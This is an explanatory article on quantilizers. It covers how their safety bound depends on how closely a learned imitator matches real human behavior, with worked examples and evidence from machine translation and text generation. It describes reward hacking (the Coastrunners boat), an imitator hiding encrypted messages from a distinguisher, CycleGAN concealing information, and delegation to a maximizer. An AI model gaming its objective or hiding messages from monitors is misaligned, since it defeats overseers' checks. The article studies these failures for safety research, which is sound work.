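# The gap between real human behavior and a learned imitation of it, and what it does to a quantilizer's safety guarantee

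## What a quantilizer promises, and about whom

A quantilizer is a proposed kind of AI agent that picks at random among the best few percent of the actions a trusted source, usually people, might take. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, proposed the design in 2015 as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action they can find. Its main attraction is a mathematical guarantee that, on average, a quantilizer does at most a fixed multiple of the harm its trusted source would do. In practice, nobody has direct access to the probabilities with which people act, so a quantilizer has to draw on a learned model of people. The guarantee is then relative to the harm the model would do, and it holds relative to real people only to the extent that the model matches them.

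### Why not take the best action?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An expected utility maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility, and AI researchers commonly use it as their model of an ideal agent.

Designers rarely manage to write down everything they care about. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer that is meant to make money on the stock market but has no term in its utility function for causing a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a small, real case, in which an agent learning the racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by circling forever around a single boost and never finished the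 race. A stronger search makes the problem worse, since an agent that considers more actions has more chances to find one that scores well because of something the designer left out.

People seldom do such things, even when their instructions would allow it. A researcher whose job is to lower cancer rates does not try to give patients some other fatal disease instead. What people ordinarily do therefore reflects information that the utility function lacks. An agent that copied people would benefit from this information but perform no better than they do. Taylor proposes a compromise in which human behavior determines which actions are available and how likely each one is, and the utility function selects among them.

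### The definition

A quantilizer needs a utility function, a fraction q between 0 and 1, and a base distribution, which gives a probability for each action the agent could take. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps actions from the top of the ranking until their base probabilities add up to q, and draws one at random in proportion to those probabilities. With q = 1, it reproduces the base distribution. As q shrinks toward 0, it approaches a maximizer restricted to actions that have some probability under the base distribution.

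Suppose an office wants to cut its electricity bill, and the utility function counts only the money saved. The second column below gives invented probabilities that the office's employees would choose each of four measures.

| Measure | Employees | Saving | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut off the ventilation | 5% | $40,000 | 25% | 100% |
| Replace the old cooling unit | 15% | $20,000 | 75% | 0 |
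| Negotiate a cheaper tariff | 30% | $10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Turn off lights in empty rooms | 50% | $2,000 | 0 | 0 |

The two most profitable measures have a combined probability of 20%, so a quantilizer with q = 0.2 keeps only these and multiplies their probabilities by five. Its expected saving is $25,000, against $9,000 for the employees. It also shuts off the ventilation five times as often as they would, which is bad for everyone in the building, but the utility function doesn't account for that. When the cutoff falls in the middle of an action, that action gets whatever probability remains. For example, at q = 0.1, shutting off the ventilation and replacing the cooling unit each get 50%.

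### The cost bound

The factor of five is the most that a quantilizer with q = 0.2 can ever add. Keeping a fraction q of the probability and rescaling it to 100% multiplies each surviving probability by 1/q, an action at the cutoff gets no more than that, and the rest drop to zero. So if P(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a,

P(a) ≤ base(a)/q for every action a.

Now let c(a) be the cost of action a. It can be any function at all, known or unknown, as long as it is never negative. Then

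expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ P(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (base(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution.

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most a fixed multiple of its base distribution's. In MIRI's figures, that multiple is 10 for an agent that picks from the top 10% of actions and 100 for one that picks from the top 1%. The proof doesn't use the utility function, so the bound holds no matter how badly the designer wrote that function.

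A quantilizer also gets the most utility of any agent that meets this bound for every possible cost. An agent that takes some action with more than 1/q times its base probability breaks the bound if all the cost lies in that action. An agent that meets the bound for every possible cost must therefore keep the probability of each action a at or below base(a)/q. The way to get the most utility under those ceilings is to fill up the best actions first, which is what a quantilizer does. The post *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* derives the same agent by penalizing the largest ratio between an agent's action probabilities and those of the base distribution.

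More familiar ways of mixing imitation with optimization lack this property. Carey considers agents that maximize a weighted sum of utility and closeness to human behavior. Such an agent can take the same action every time, which raises that action's probability from base(a) to 1. If people would take the action once in a billion occasions, the agent multiplies its probability by a billion.

The guarantee depends on the condition that costs are never negative. Carey divides an agent's true performance into the utility the designer wrote down and a remainder the designer left out. If the remainder can only subtract, and subtracts k on average when people act, then a quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected utility minus k/q. But if the remainder also contains large benefits, a quantilizer could discard the very human actions that produce them. Carey proves that if hidden benefits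 and losses are both unlimited, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee.

The bound also applies to only one choice at a time. An agent that quantilizes twice, with q = 1/8 each time, can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. After T choices, the factor can reach (1/q)^T. This doesn't weaken the guarantee if the harms from separate choices add up, but some harms come from combinations of choices, such as ordering two chemicals that are dangerous only together. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games for this reason. One remedy is to treat a whole plan as a single action and quantilize once over plans, so an "action" can be as long as a research program.

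### Best-of-n sampling

A quantilizer can't rank every possible action when the actions are paragraphs of text or month-long plans. The practical approximation is best-of-n sampling, which draws n actions from the base distribution, scores them, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Language model developers have used this method for years for other purposes. For example, Meta trained Llama 2 partly on outputs selected this way.

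Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities for the case where no two outputs have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than output y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

F(y) and F⁻(y) both lie between 0 and 1 and differ by the base probability of y, so their nth powers differ by at most n × base(y). The same bound follows more directly from the fact that y can win only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n × base(y). So best-of-n has the same cost bound, with n in place of 1/q.

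Best-of-n has no sharp cutoff, however. With n = 5, the office above would shut off its ventilation 23% of the time, replace the cooling unit 45% of the time, negotiate a new tariff 30% of the time, and only turn off lights the remaining 3%. For large n, there is a 37% chance that no draw lands in the top 1/n of the distribution, and best-of-n then returns an action that a true quantilizer would have excluded. This loses some utility but leaves the bound intact. With somewhat more computation, one can also build an exact quantilizer by estimating the score that marks the top fraction q and then drawing actions until one exceeds it.

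Either way, picking the best one in a thousand takes about a thousand draws. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on building quantilizers out of language models, doubts that the approach could compete with training a bigger model because it needs so much computation. The utility gained also depends on the scoring, and *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* points out that best-of-n is only as effective as the model that ranks the samples.

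### Where the base distribution comes from

All of this assumes that we already have the base distribution. Nobody knows how to write down the probability of each thing a sensible person might do to cut an electricity bill, let alone to cure a disease. The natural substitute, which Taylor's paper already considered, is to train a model on records of human actions and sample from it. With a language model, this can be as simple as writing a prompt that describes a good person with a certain task and asks for that person's plan.

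The basic training method is behavioral cloning. The training data consists of situations, each paired with the action a human took in it. The model gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the model to raise the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's action. This average is highest when the model's probabilities match how often people take each action. For example, if people turn left at a junction 70% of the time, a model that gives "left" a probability x scores 0.7 log x + 0.3 log(1 − x) on average, which is highest at x = 0.7. A language model that learns to predict the next word of human text is trained the same way, with words as the actions.

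Let the human distribution, h(a), be the probability that the real humans would take action a in a given situation, and let m(a) be the probability that the trained model, the imitator, gives to the same action. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would make m equal h. Real training falls short of this, and the difference between h and m is the fidelity gap. A quantilizer built on the imitator uses m as its base distribution, so its cost bound is a multiple of the imitator's expected cost, not the humans'.

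Carey built quantilizers of this kind and tested them on three simulated tasks, with utility functions that were deliberately poor guides to the real goal. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should hop forward, but the utility function measured only how far it leaned. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to maximize its score, leaned forward and fell over. To make the quantilizers, Carey used the flawed utility function to rank thousands of recordings of people playing, kept the top fraction, and trained small networks to imitate it. On all three tasks the quantilizers did better at the real goal than the agents that maximized utility. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation on Hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, a car that must climb out of a valley and a pinball game. The theory offered a guarantee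 only for pinball. Carey names two possible sources of error. The networks learn from a sample of human play rather than the distribution behind it, and they only approximate the quantilizer that the theorem describes. The experiments do not show how much each contributed.

### What the bound would give with real humans

Suppose that one of the plans a person might produce for some task is disastrous, that people would choose it once in a billion occasions (h = 10⁻⁹), and that it scores extremely well on the utility function. A maximizer that finds this plan will carry it out. A quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ that drew on the real humans would choose it with probability at most 10⁻⁹/10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. Over a million such tasks, one would expect at most one disaster, and the plans would come from the top tenth of a percent of what people can come up with. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on the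 disaster, but the bound holds even if nobody knows which plan is dangerous.

But the number 10⁻⁹ has a meaning only if we know what h is, and that is less obvious than it looks. In an online discussion of quantilizers, one reader asked where a spread of human actions would come from. The reader argued that a very good predictor would predict with near certainty what a given person will do in a given situation. A worse predictor would spread its probabilities more widely, but that spread would reflect the learning algorithm more than the person.

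Both parts of the objection have merit. If a predictor assigns 99.99% probability to one action, a quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ can put at most a tenth of its probability on all other actions combined, so it does little more than copy the person. If the predictor is uncertain only because it lacks information, the quantilizer has many actions to choose from, but these are partly guesses that aren't based on how people actually behave. The reader wondered whether people could help by deliberately acting at random, but did not see how they would do it.

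The respondent said there was no great answer. But people often fail to take an action because it never occurred to them, and much less often because they considered it and decided it was bad, according to the respondent. A designer could therefore vary the person's starting conditions and collect the resulting actions, for instance by reordering the options, making the person feel slightly warmer, or having them think of a random word first. Each variation can go wrong in particular cases, such as changing the temperature when the decision is whether to wear a jacket, but the respondent expected most to be harmless, especially if designers chose them separately for each field.

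On this view h is partly a design choice. It is the frequency of each action over all the people and circumstances that fit some description of the situation, and the spread comes from whatever the description leaves unspecified. A probability of 10⁻⁹ then means that people choose the disastrous plan on one in a billion occasions that fit the description. This definition also suits behavioral cloning, because an imitator learns only from what the records contain, and people whose recorded situations look identical still act differently. But changing the description changes h, so the cost bound has a definite meaning only once the designer has settled on a description. In an example from *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, asking a language model for the plan of a "good and extremely capable person" yields better plans than asking for a good person's, but it also raises the odds of a bad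 outcome, since capable people can do more damage by mistake.

Even then, the bound is relative. It limits a quantilizer to a multiple of the harm that people would do, so if their ordinary behavior in some situation is dangerous, a limit of a thousand times that danger doesn't make the quantilizer safe. We must separately assume that ordinary human behavior is safe enough to start from. If that holds, the safety of a quantilizer built on an imitator depends on how m differs from h, especially for the rare actions that do the most harm.

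## A quantilizer on a learned human model: how imitation error enters the bound

The people who first proposed quantilizers expected to learn the base distribution from examples. *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, an earlier post by Taylor that contains much of the idea, describes a hypothetical factory that can build food atom by atom. The operators show the system some ordinary burritos. It learns a probability distribution over burritos from them, then makes new ones that aren't too improbable under that distribution. In MIRI's 2015 summary of quantilizers, the system learns a distribution over human actions instead.

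Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the choice of base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from it has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. They also treat learning to imitate a person as an open problem. In their example, a system has a large collection of one person's answers to past questions and must answer new questions as that person would. They ask what training would guarantee that the system eventually does this reliably, but offer no such method. They also doubt that imitation can scale to hard tasks, since copying an engineer who is designing a new jet engine might require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, which could be harder to learn than engineering.

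The cost bound determines what kind of guarantee a quantilizer needs from its imitator.

### The likelihood-ratio condition

A quantilizer that draws on an imitator takes action a with probability at most m(a)/q. Suppose the imitator never makes an action more than R times as likely as people do:

m(a) ≤ R × h(a) for every action a.

Then P(a) ≤ m(a)/q ≤ R × h(a)/q, and summing over actions as before gives

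expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (R/q) × expected cost of the humans.

The fraction m(a)/h(a) is the action's likelihood ratio, and R is an upper limit on it. R is at least 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and it equals 1 only if the imitator matches people exactly. With q = 0.01 and R = 5, a quantilizer does at most 500 times the harm that people would do.

To guarantee this bound for every non-negative cost, the condition must hold for every action with m(a) no larger than q. Suppose it fails for one such action, so that m(a) > R × h(a). If the utility function ranks this action first, the quantilizer takes it with probability m(a)/q. If all the cost also lies in this action, the expected cost is more than R/q times the humans'. Designers can't rule out this coincidence in advance, because they don't know which costs they have overlooked. For actions with m(a) above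 q, the condition is stricter than necessary, because the quantilizer's probability of taking them can't exceed 1, but dangerous actions are rarely so common.

If people never take an action and the imitator gives it any probability at all, no finite R works. Carey proves a similar result for agents in general: if an agent gives some probability to an action that is absent from the human distribution, then some possible hidden cost that people never incur would make the agent's expected performance arbitrarily bad. Learned models usually do give such actions some probability. For example, *Learning a concept using only positive examples* points out that Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis, never gives any burrito a probability of exactly zero. Standard language models never assign a probability of zero either, because they compute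 probabilities with a formula that always yields positive numbers.

The post measures the logarithm of the largest ratio between two distributions, known as the Rényi divergence of infinite order, in "bits of unnaturalness". Errors add on this scale. A quantilizer with q = 1/1024 is at most 10 bits from its imitator, so if the imitator is 10 bits from people, the quantilizer is at most 20 bits from them, a factor of about a million.

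### A dangerous error that barely affects training

In the earlier example of the disastrous plan (h = 10⁻⁹), a quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ that sampled from real human behavior would choose the plan with probability at most 10⁻⁶. Suppose the imitator gives the plan a probability of m = 10⁻⁵. The quantilizer could choose it with probability up to 10⁻⁵/10⁻³ = 10⁻². Over a million tasks, the upper bound on the expected number of disasters rises from one to 10,000.

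Behavioral cloning gives the imitator little reason to correct this error. Its training loss, the average of −log m(a) over the actions people took, exceeds the lowest possible value by the KL divergence with the human distribution first:

KL(h‖m) = Σ h(a) log(h(a)/m(a)).

Suppose the imitator's only error is to overestimate the disastrous plan's probability, with its other probabilities scaled down to make room. Those other probabilities are then too low by about one part in 100,000, which adds about 10⁻⁵ nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the loss. The disastrous plan's own term in the sum is about a thousand times smaller. Even 100,000 recorded human actions would favor the exact model over this one by only about 1 nat, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

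An error of the same size in the other direction raises the loss much more, because KL(h‖m) weights each action by how often people take it. If people choose some sensible plan 1% of the time and the imitator gives it 1/10,000 of that probability, the loss rises by about 0.08 nats, or 8,000 times as much.

### How spurious probability captures a quantilizer

Suppose people would never take the highest-ranked actions, but the imitator gives them a total probability of s. The quantilizer then takes one of these actions with probability s/q, or with certainty if s is at least q.

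Suppose an imitator of the office workers in the earlier example assigns a 1% probability to tampering with the electricity meter, which no employee would do. Tampering would cut the bill by $60,000, more than any other measure.

| q | Tampering, quantilizer on real employees | Tampering, quantilizer on the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100% |

When a quantilizer draws on the behavior of real employees, halving q doubles the limit on harm, so a smaller q trades safety for performance at a known rate. With a learned imitator, there is a value of q below which the quantilizer picks only among the imitator's mistakes. At q = 0.001, it is enough for the imitator to put 0.1% of its probability on actions people would never take, an error that adds only about 0.001 nats to the training loss.

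How much harm these mistakes do depends on where they rank by utility. If they were spread evenly over the ranking, they would make up the same small share of the top fraction as of the whole, and selection wouldn't amplify them. Many mistakes are garbled or pointless actions that would rank low. But some actions rank high because the utility function omits the reason people avoid them. For example, handing the task to a maximizer would be a very effective way to get utility. MIRI discusses this possibility and answers that a quantilizer won't do it if the base distribution makes such delegation sufficiently unlikely. With a learned base distribution, the imitator must therefore assign a low enough probability to this particular action, which would rank near the top.

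The burrito factory can fail in the same way. It may be unable to print most burritos, so its designers might restrict the learned distribution to the ones it can print. If all of these contain dangerous nanomachines, the factory is certain to make a dangerous burrito, no matter how improbable dangerous burritos were before the restriction. The restriction is equivalent to quantilizing with a utility of 1 for printable burritos and 0 for the rest, with q equal to the total probability of the printable ones. The post proposes measuring that probability and treating a very low value as a sign of danger.

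### Other measures of the gap

Researchers usually measure a learned model's error with some kind of average, because they can't estimate the largest likelihood ratio from data. These averages give weaker guarantees.

If the total variation distance between h and m is ε, the imitator and the humans give any event probabilities that differ by at most ε. When no action costs more than C, the imitator's expected cost is at most εC above the humans', so

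expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the humans + εC/q.

In the running example, ε is about 10⁻⁵ and the added term is C/100. If ε is as large as q, the added term is C and the guarantee is empty. Guarantees for plain imitators often have this form too. For example, *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) shows that if an imitator's behavior over a whole run is within ε of the demonstrator's, their total costs over T steps differ by at most 2εT times the largest cost of a step. When that largest cost is a catastrophe, ε has to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

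Total variation is also a poor way to restrain an optimizer. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an agent that maximizes utility within a fixed total variation distance of a base distribution. They prove that it makes only the highest-utility actions more likely, even if the base distribution is a perfect copy of a trusted human. If the limit is 1%, the agent can therefore move 1% of its probability onto an action that people would never take.

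A limit on the training loss is a limit on KL(h‖m). If the imitator gives a total probability s to actions people never take, only 1 − s is left for everything people do. KL(h‖m) is then at least −log(1 − s), with equality when the imitator shrinks all the human probabilities by the same factor. So KL(h‖m) ≤ ε allows s to be as large as 1 − e^(−ε), which is about ε when ε is small. To guarantee that a quantilizer with q = 10⁻³ takes an action people never take at most once in a million tasks, the training loss would have to be within about 10⁻⁹ nats of its minimum.

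One can also give large ratios more weight by squaring them. Let M be the average of (m(a)/h(a))² over the actions people take. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × √(M × the humans' average squared cost).

This bound needs no maximum cost, but it is loose for rare disasters. If people cause a disaster with probability h, the bound only limits the imitator's probability to √(M × h). With h = 10⁻⁹ and q = 10⁻³, this limits the quantilizer's probability to about 3%, even for an exact imitator (M = 1). The true limit in that case is one in a million.

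The table compares the measures for an imitator that is wrong only about the disastrous plan.

| Measure | Exact imitator | h = 10⁻⁹, m = 10⁻⁵ | h = 0, m = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio m/h | 1 | 10,000 | infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| KL(h‖m), in nats | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| KL(m‖h), in nats | 0 | 0.00008 | infinite |
| Average squared ratio M | 1 | 1.1 | infinite |

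The KL divergence with the imitator's distribution as the first argument is infinite if the imitator ever does something people never do, but it stays tiny if people do the same thing once in a billion occasions. Only the maximum ratio of the imitator's probability to the human probability h is very high in both cases, and computing it requires knowing h for actions so rare that the records may not contain them.

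### Why small KL divergences don't combine

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which limits the distance from A to C to the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. A quantilizer that is close to its imitator in KL divergence is therefore not guaranteed to be close to people, even if the imitator is. Ordinary distances do obey the inequality, and so does the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is why the bits of unnaturalness added up.

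Cohen and colleagues prove this for KL-regularized reinforcement learning, the common way of training language models for reward while penalizing their KL divergence from an imitator. Let P be the trained policy, m the imitator, and h the human policy. For any ε > 0, KL(P‖m) and KL(h‖m) can both be at most ε while KL(P‖h) is infinite.

The proof needs only one action, which an agent either takes or doesn't. The humans never take it. The imitator takes it with probability x, where x is ε/2 or 1/2, whichever is smaller, and the policy is identical to the imitator. Then:

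- KL(P‖m) = 0, because the two are the same.
- KL(h‖m) = −log(1 − x), which is at most 2x for any x up to 1/2, and so at most ε.
- KL(P‖h) contains the term x log(x/0), which is infinite.

Training on human data makes KL(h‖m) small, so the imitator seldom leaves out actions that people take. Safety depends on the imitator not adding actions that people don't take, which a small KL(h‖m) doesn't ensure. More careful learning may not remove these additions. Cohen and colleagues argue that in an unfamiliar situation, a well-calibrated imitator must give some probability to actions the human would never take, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out.

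### Overestimates and underestimates

The likelihood-ratio condition restricts only overestimates of an action's probability. If the imitator gives an action a lower probability than it has under real human behavior, the quantilizer does less harm through that action than the bound allows. But probabilities add up to 1, so an ordinary imitator that underestimates some actions must overestimate others. An imitator can avoid this by deliberately underestimating and handing the remaining decisions to a human.

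Underestimates make a quantilizer less useful. In an example from the early discussion of quantilizers, an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way people do. When it imitates a person filling in the grid, it rarely gets the puzzle right. Suppose it succeeds once in a million attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks grids by correctness then solves at most one puzzle in 10,000, even though the person and the AI can each solve them. With q = 10⁻⁶ it would solve the puzzle every time, but the limit on expected harm would rise to a million times the imitator's expected harm. So underestimates can reduce safety indirectly, if designers respond by lowering q. An agent with a weaker penalty, such as one on KL divergence, could solve the puzzle more easily, but it might make some solutions far more likely than the base distribution does, and the limit on harm would no longer hold.

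An imitator can also underestimate the probability of normal behavior because of an accident in its data. In *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, cosmic rays have raised the level of carbon-14 in the food chain, so all the example burritos are slightly radioactive. A system that learns radioactivity as a feature of burritos will treat ordinary ones as abnormal. Taylor's original post raises the more general problem that any new method of making burritos produces ones that were improbable under the old methods, so a system that avoids everything improbable could be paralyzed.

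### Errors over many decisions

An imitator of written text generates one word at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its words. The likelihood ratios multiply in the same way. If the imitator makes each word of a 1,000-word plan 1% too likely, the whole plan is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times too likely. To keep the ratio for the plan below 10, the imitator could make each word at most 0.23% too likely.

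The remedy for repeated quantilization is to treat the whole plan as one action, so that the factor 1/q enters the bound only once. This doesn't help with this problem, because the imitator still produces the plan word by word and R is still a product of 1,000 ratios.

Assuming 1,000 overestimates in a row is pessimistic, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in most texts. But the imitator too often produces texts whose probability it overestimates, and the quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring draws. If the scores also favor those texts, the errors no longer cancel.

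KL divergence grows more slowly because the expected divergences of the separate decisions add instead of multiplying. But a divergence of only 10⁻⁵ nats per word comes to 0.01 nats over 1,000 words, which allows about 1% of the imitator's plans to be ones that no person would write. That is ten times the share needed to fill the top 0.1% of plans, from which a quantilizer with q = 0.001 samples. These figures also assume that the error per decision stays constant, but an imitator's mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar situations where it makes more of them.

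### What each training method misses

Taylor and colleagues hoped that better training methods would give better guarantees, and suggested two. In adversarial training, a second system, the distinguisher, classifies answers as the imitator's or a human's, and the imitator scores better when its answers are classified as human. The other method is log-probability training, as in behavioral cloning. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment and other subjects, compares the two.

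An advantage of adversarial training is that the distinguisher can detect outright failure. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator doesn't, the distinguisher can identify the imitator's grids by checking them. With log-probability training, a poor score is harder to interpret because the best achievable score depends on how predictable people are, which nobody knows in advance. A loss of 2 nats could mean that people are that unpredictable or that the imitator is missing something important.

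Log-probability training also requires the imitator to calculate probabilities, which can be much harder than producing answers. For example, an imitator can easily copy someone who multiplies two large secret primes and announces the result, but it would have to factor a given result to calculate that result's probability. Taylor and colleagues mention this kind of restriction as a drawback of variational autoencoders, a type of neural network they otherwise considered promising for the task.

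Adversarial training, by contrast, misses any difference that the distinguisher can't detect. If the distinguisher can check grammar but not content, the imitator learns only to write grammatically. A more intelligent distinguisher doesn't always help, as Taylor and colleagues show with a system that draws pictures of cats. The finest details of its pictures should be random, but the system could use them to send a third party a message encrypted with that party's public key. Without the private key, nobody can distinguish the message from random noise, yet the likelihood ratio can be enormous. A particular 100-bit message would appear by chance in one of 2¹⁰⁰ human pictures, so if every picture from the imitator contains it, those pictures are about 10³⁰ times too likely.

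Clark (2017), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, describes a finding by researchers with Google about CycleGAN, an adversarially trained system that converts one kind of image into another. Without anyone intending it, the network learned during training to hide extra information in the images it generated, which helped it reconstruct the originals.

Arbital says that log-probability training has no such problem. This is right for an imitator that puts messages in all its pictures, because it would give almost no probability to the pictures people actually produce, and its loss would be huge. But putting messages in only 0.1% of its pictures adds just 0.001 nats to an imitator's loss, and if those pictures rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 will choose only from them. Adversarial training gives little protection here, even with the best possible distinguisher. When half the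 pictures it sees come from people, that distinguisher is right with probability 1/2 + ε/2, where ε is the total variation distance between the imitator's pictures and people's. For ε = 0.001, that is 50.05% of the time.

A suggestion from the online discussion of quantilizers comes closer to the likelihood-ratio condition. The distinguisher would bet that an action came from the imitator, winning one dollar if it did and losing R dollars if it came from a person. It can profit exactly when it recognizes some set of actions that the imitator is more than R times as likely to take as a person is. Training would continue until no profitable bet remains. The resulting guarantee covers only the costs that a learner can recognize. The distinguisher would still need to see a rare action before it could learn to bet on it.

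### Christiano's objection and "meeting halfway"

All of this treats closeness to human behavior as the goal. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned that goal in a post republished on Arbital as *Against mimicry*. He saw the appeal of an AI that does what its user would do, since it wouldn't plot to take over the world unless its user would. His main objection was that machines and people have different abilities, so a machine often can't match a person exactly, and its closest match may be useless.

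In his example, a person stacking blocks succeeds in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. A robot can stack the blocks too, but it takes 10 seconds, whereas it can fail in almost exactly the way a person does. The robot then imitates the person best by failing every time, whether we measure imitation by how likely the two are to do the same thing, how hard they are to tell apart, or how low the KL divergence is. The likelihood-ratio condition also permits constant failure, which has a ratio of 1/0.05 = 20. It forbids the slow stacking we want, which has an infinite ratio because the person never does it.

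Returning to maximization, which Christiano describes as the obvious response, could bring back the problems that imitation was meant to avoid. One way to do it would be to have people rate how well the robot reproduces the intended behavior and train it to get high ratings. In September 2015 he instead proposed a game with three players, which appears in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Hugh, a human, has to perform the task successfully, and within that constraint tries to look like the AI. Arthur, the AI, gets a reward only for passing as Hugh. Eva, another AI, tries to tell them apart. In the block example, Hugh would learn to stack the blocks slowly, and Arthur could then copy him.

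This closes the fidelity gap by moving h toward behavior that the imitator can reproduce. It can work only if Hugh and Arthur can both do the task in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur won't learn to move at all. Hugh also needs to understand how Eva tells them apart, and Christiano expected that Hugh might need considerable help from other AI systems to find a suitable way of acting.

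Christiano considered the scheme relatively safe because nothing in it optimizes for effects in the outside world, apart from Hugh's own decisions. Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognize a catastrophic action, she will attribute it to Arthur, and Arthur's training will discourage it. But Eva, like any other distinguisher, would miss a hidden message. If a quantilizer used Arthur as its base distribution, the bound on its harm would be relative to the harm Hugh does while acting like a machine. Someone would have to check that he is as safe acting this way as he is working normally.

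## Machine translation and text generation: searching a language model for its best output

The disastrous plan and the imitator that tampers with the electricity meter were invented examples, but machine translation and text generation provide real ones. The imitators there are models trained by behavioral cloning to predict human translations or text. Users can sample from such a model or search for its most probable output. The samples are often reasonable, but a thorough search tends to find outputs that no translator or author would produce.

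These searches maximize the model's own probability, whereas a quantilizer ranks actions by a separate utility function. But both select among a model's outputs, so both can find errors that random samples rarely contain.

### The most probable translation is often empty

A translation model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces an end token. Checking every possible translation would take far too long, so translation systems normally use beam search, which extends several partial translations in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. Beam search can miss the most probable translation overall.

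*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) describes a program that always finds the model's most probable translation. Each added token multiplies a translation's probability by a number below 1, so the probability can only fall. The program uses the probability of beam search's translation as its initial threshold and abandons any partial translation that falls below it. Whenever it finds a more probable complete translation, it raises the threshold to that translation's probability.

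They ran exact search on 2,169 English sentences from a standard news test set, using a model that translates into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only an end token. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, exact search scored 2.1 and beam search 30.3. Beam search did well only because it missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. With a stronger model, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8%. Excluding very short translations didn't fix this, since many of the most probable translations that remained were less than half as long as the original.

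Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, looked for the cause in models whose training data contained no empty translations. Their German–English model still gave the empty translation a log probability of −9.41, or about one in 12,000. The tokens of human translations had an average log probability of −0.51. At that average, a 20-token translation has a log probability of −10.2, or about one in 27,000, which makes it less probable than the empty translation.

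Part of the cause is label smoothing, a training technique that reserves some probability for wrong tokens. Without it, the 20-token translation has a log probability of −8.0, higher than the empty translation's −8.94. The other part is that every translation ends with the same token, whatever its length. A model that learns to stop after 15 or 25 tokens therefore gives some probability to stopping immediately. When Shi and colleagues used a different end token for each length, the log probability of the empty translation fell to −30.7, and the share of empty outputs from a very wide beam search fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

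The model's one-in-12,000 probability for the empty translation is spurious, and sampling seldom reveals it. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 translations per sentence from models for three language pairs. The samples were mostly closer to human translations in length and word choice than beam search's outputs were. On text like the training data, the samples included an empty translation for only 7% to 29% of sentences, depending on the model, and usually just one. But if a utility function ranked the empty translation first, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would return it about 8% of the time in the German–English case.

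Even a perfect model's most probable output can be bad. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and data in which one abstract in a trillion is one of ten bad texts. Each bad text has a probability of 10⁻¹³, and each good abstract only about 10⁻³⁰. A perfect model's most probable output is therefore a bad text, even though only one in a trillion of its samples is bad. This explanation doesn't cover the models that Shi and colleagues trained, which had seen no empty translations. Quantilizers also don't have this problem, because only the total probability of the bad texts matters for them, however many good texts share the rest.

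Yoshida and colleagues also searched LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and found that its most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained further on full answers to instructions.

### The unreliable tail

In longer texts, the samples have a fault too. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model, to continue 5,000 web documents by up to 200 tokens each. The table shows how often the text ended in a repeating loop, and its perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for GPT-2 to predict. A perplexity of 12 is as hard as guessing among 12 equally likely tokens at every step.

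| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Most probable token at each step | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Beam search | 1.5 | 28.9% |
| Plain sampling | 22.7 | 0.2% |
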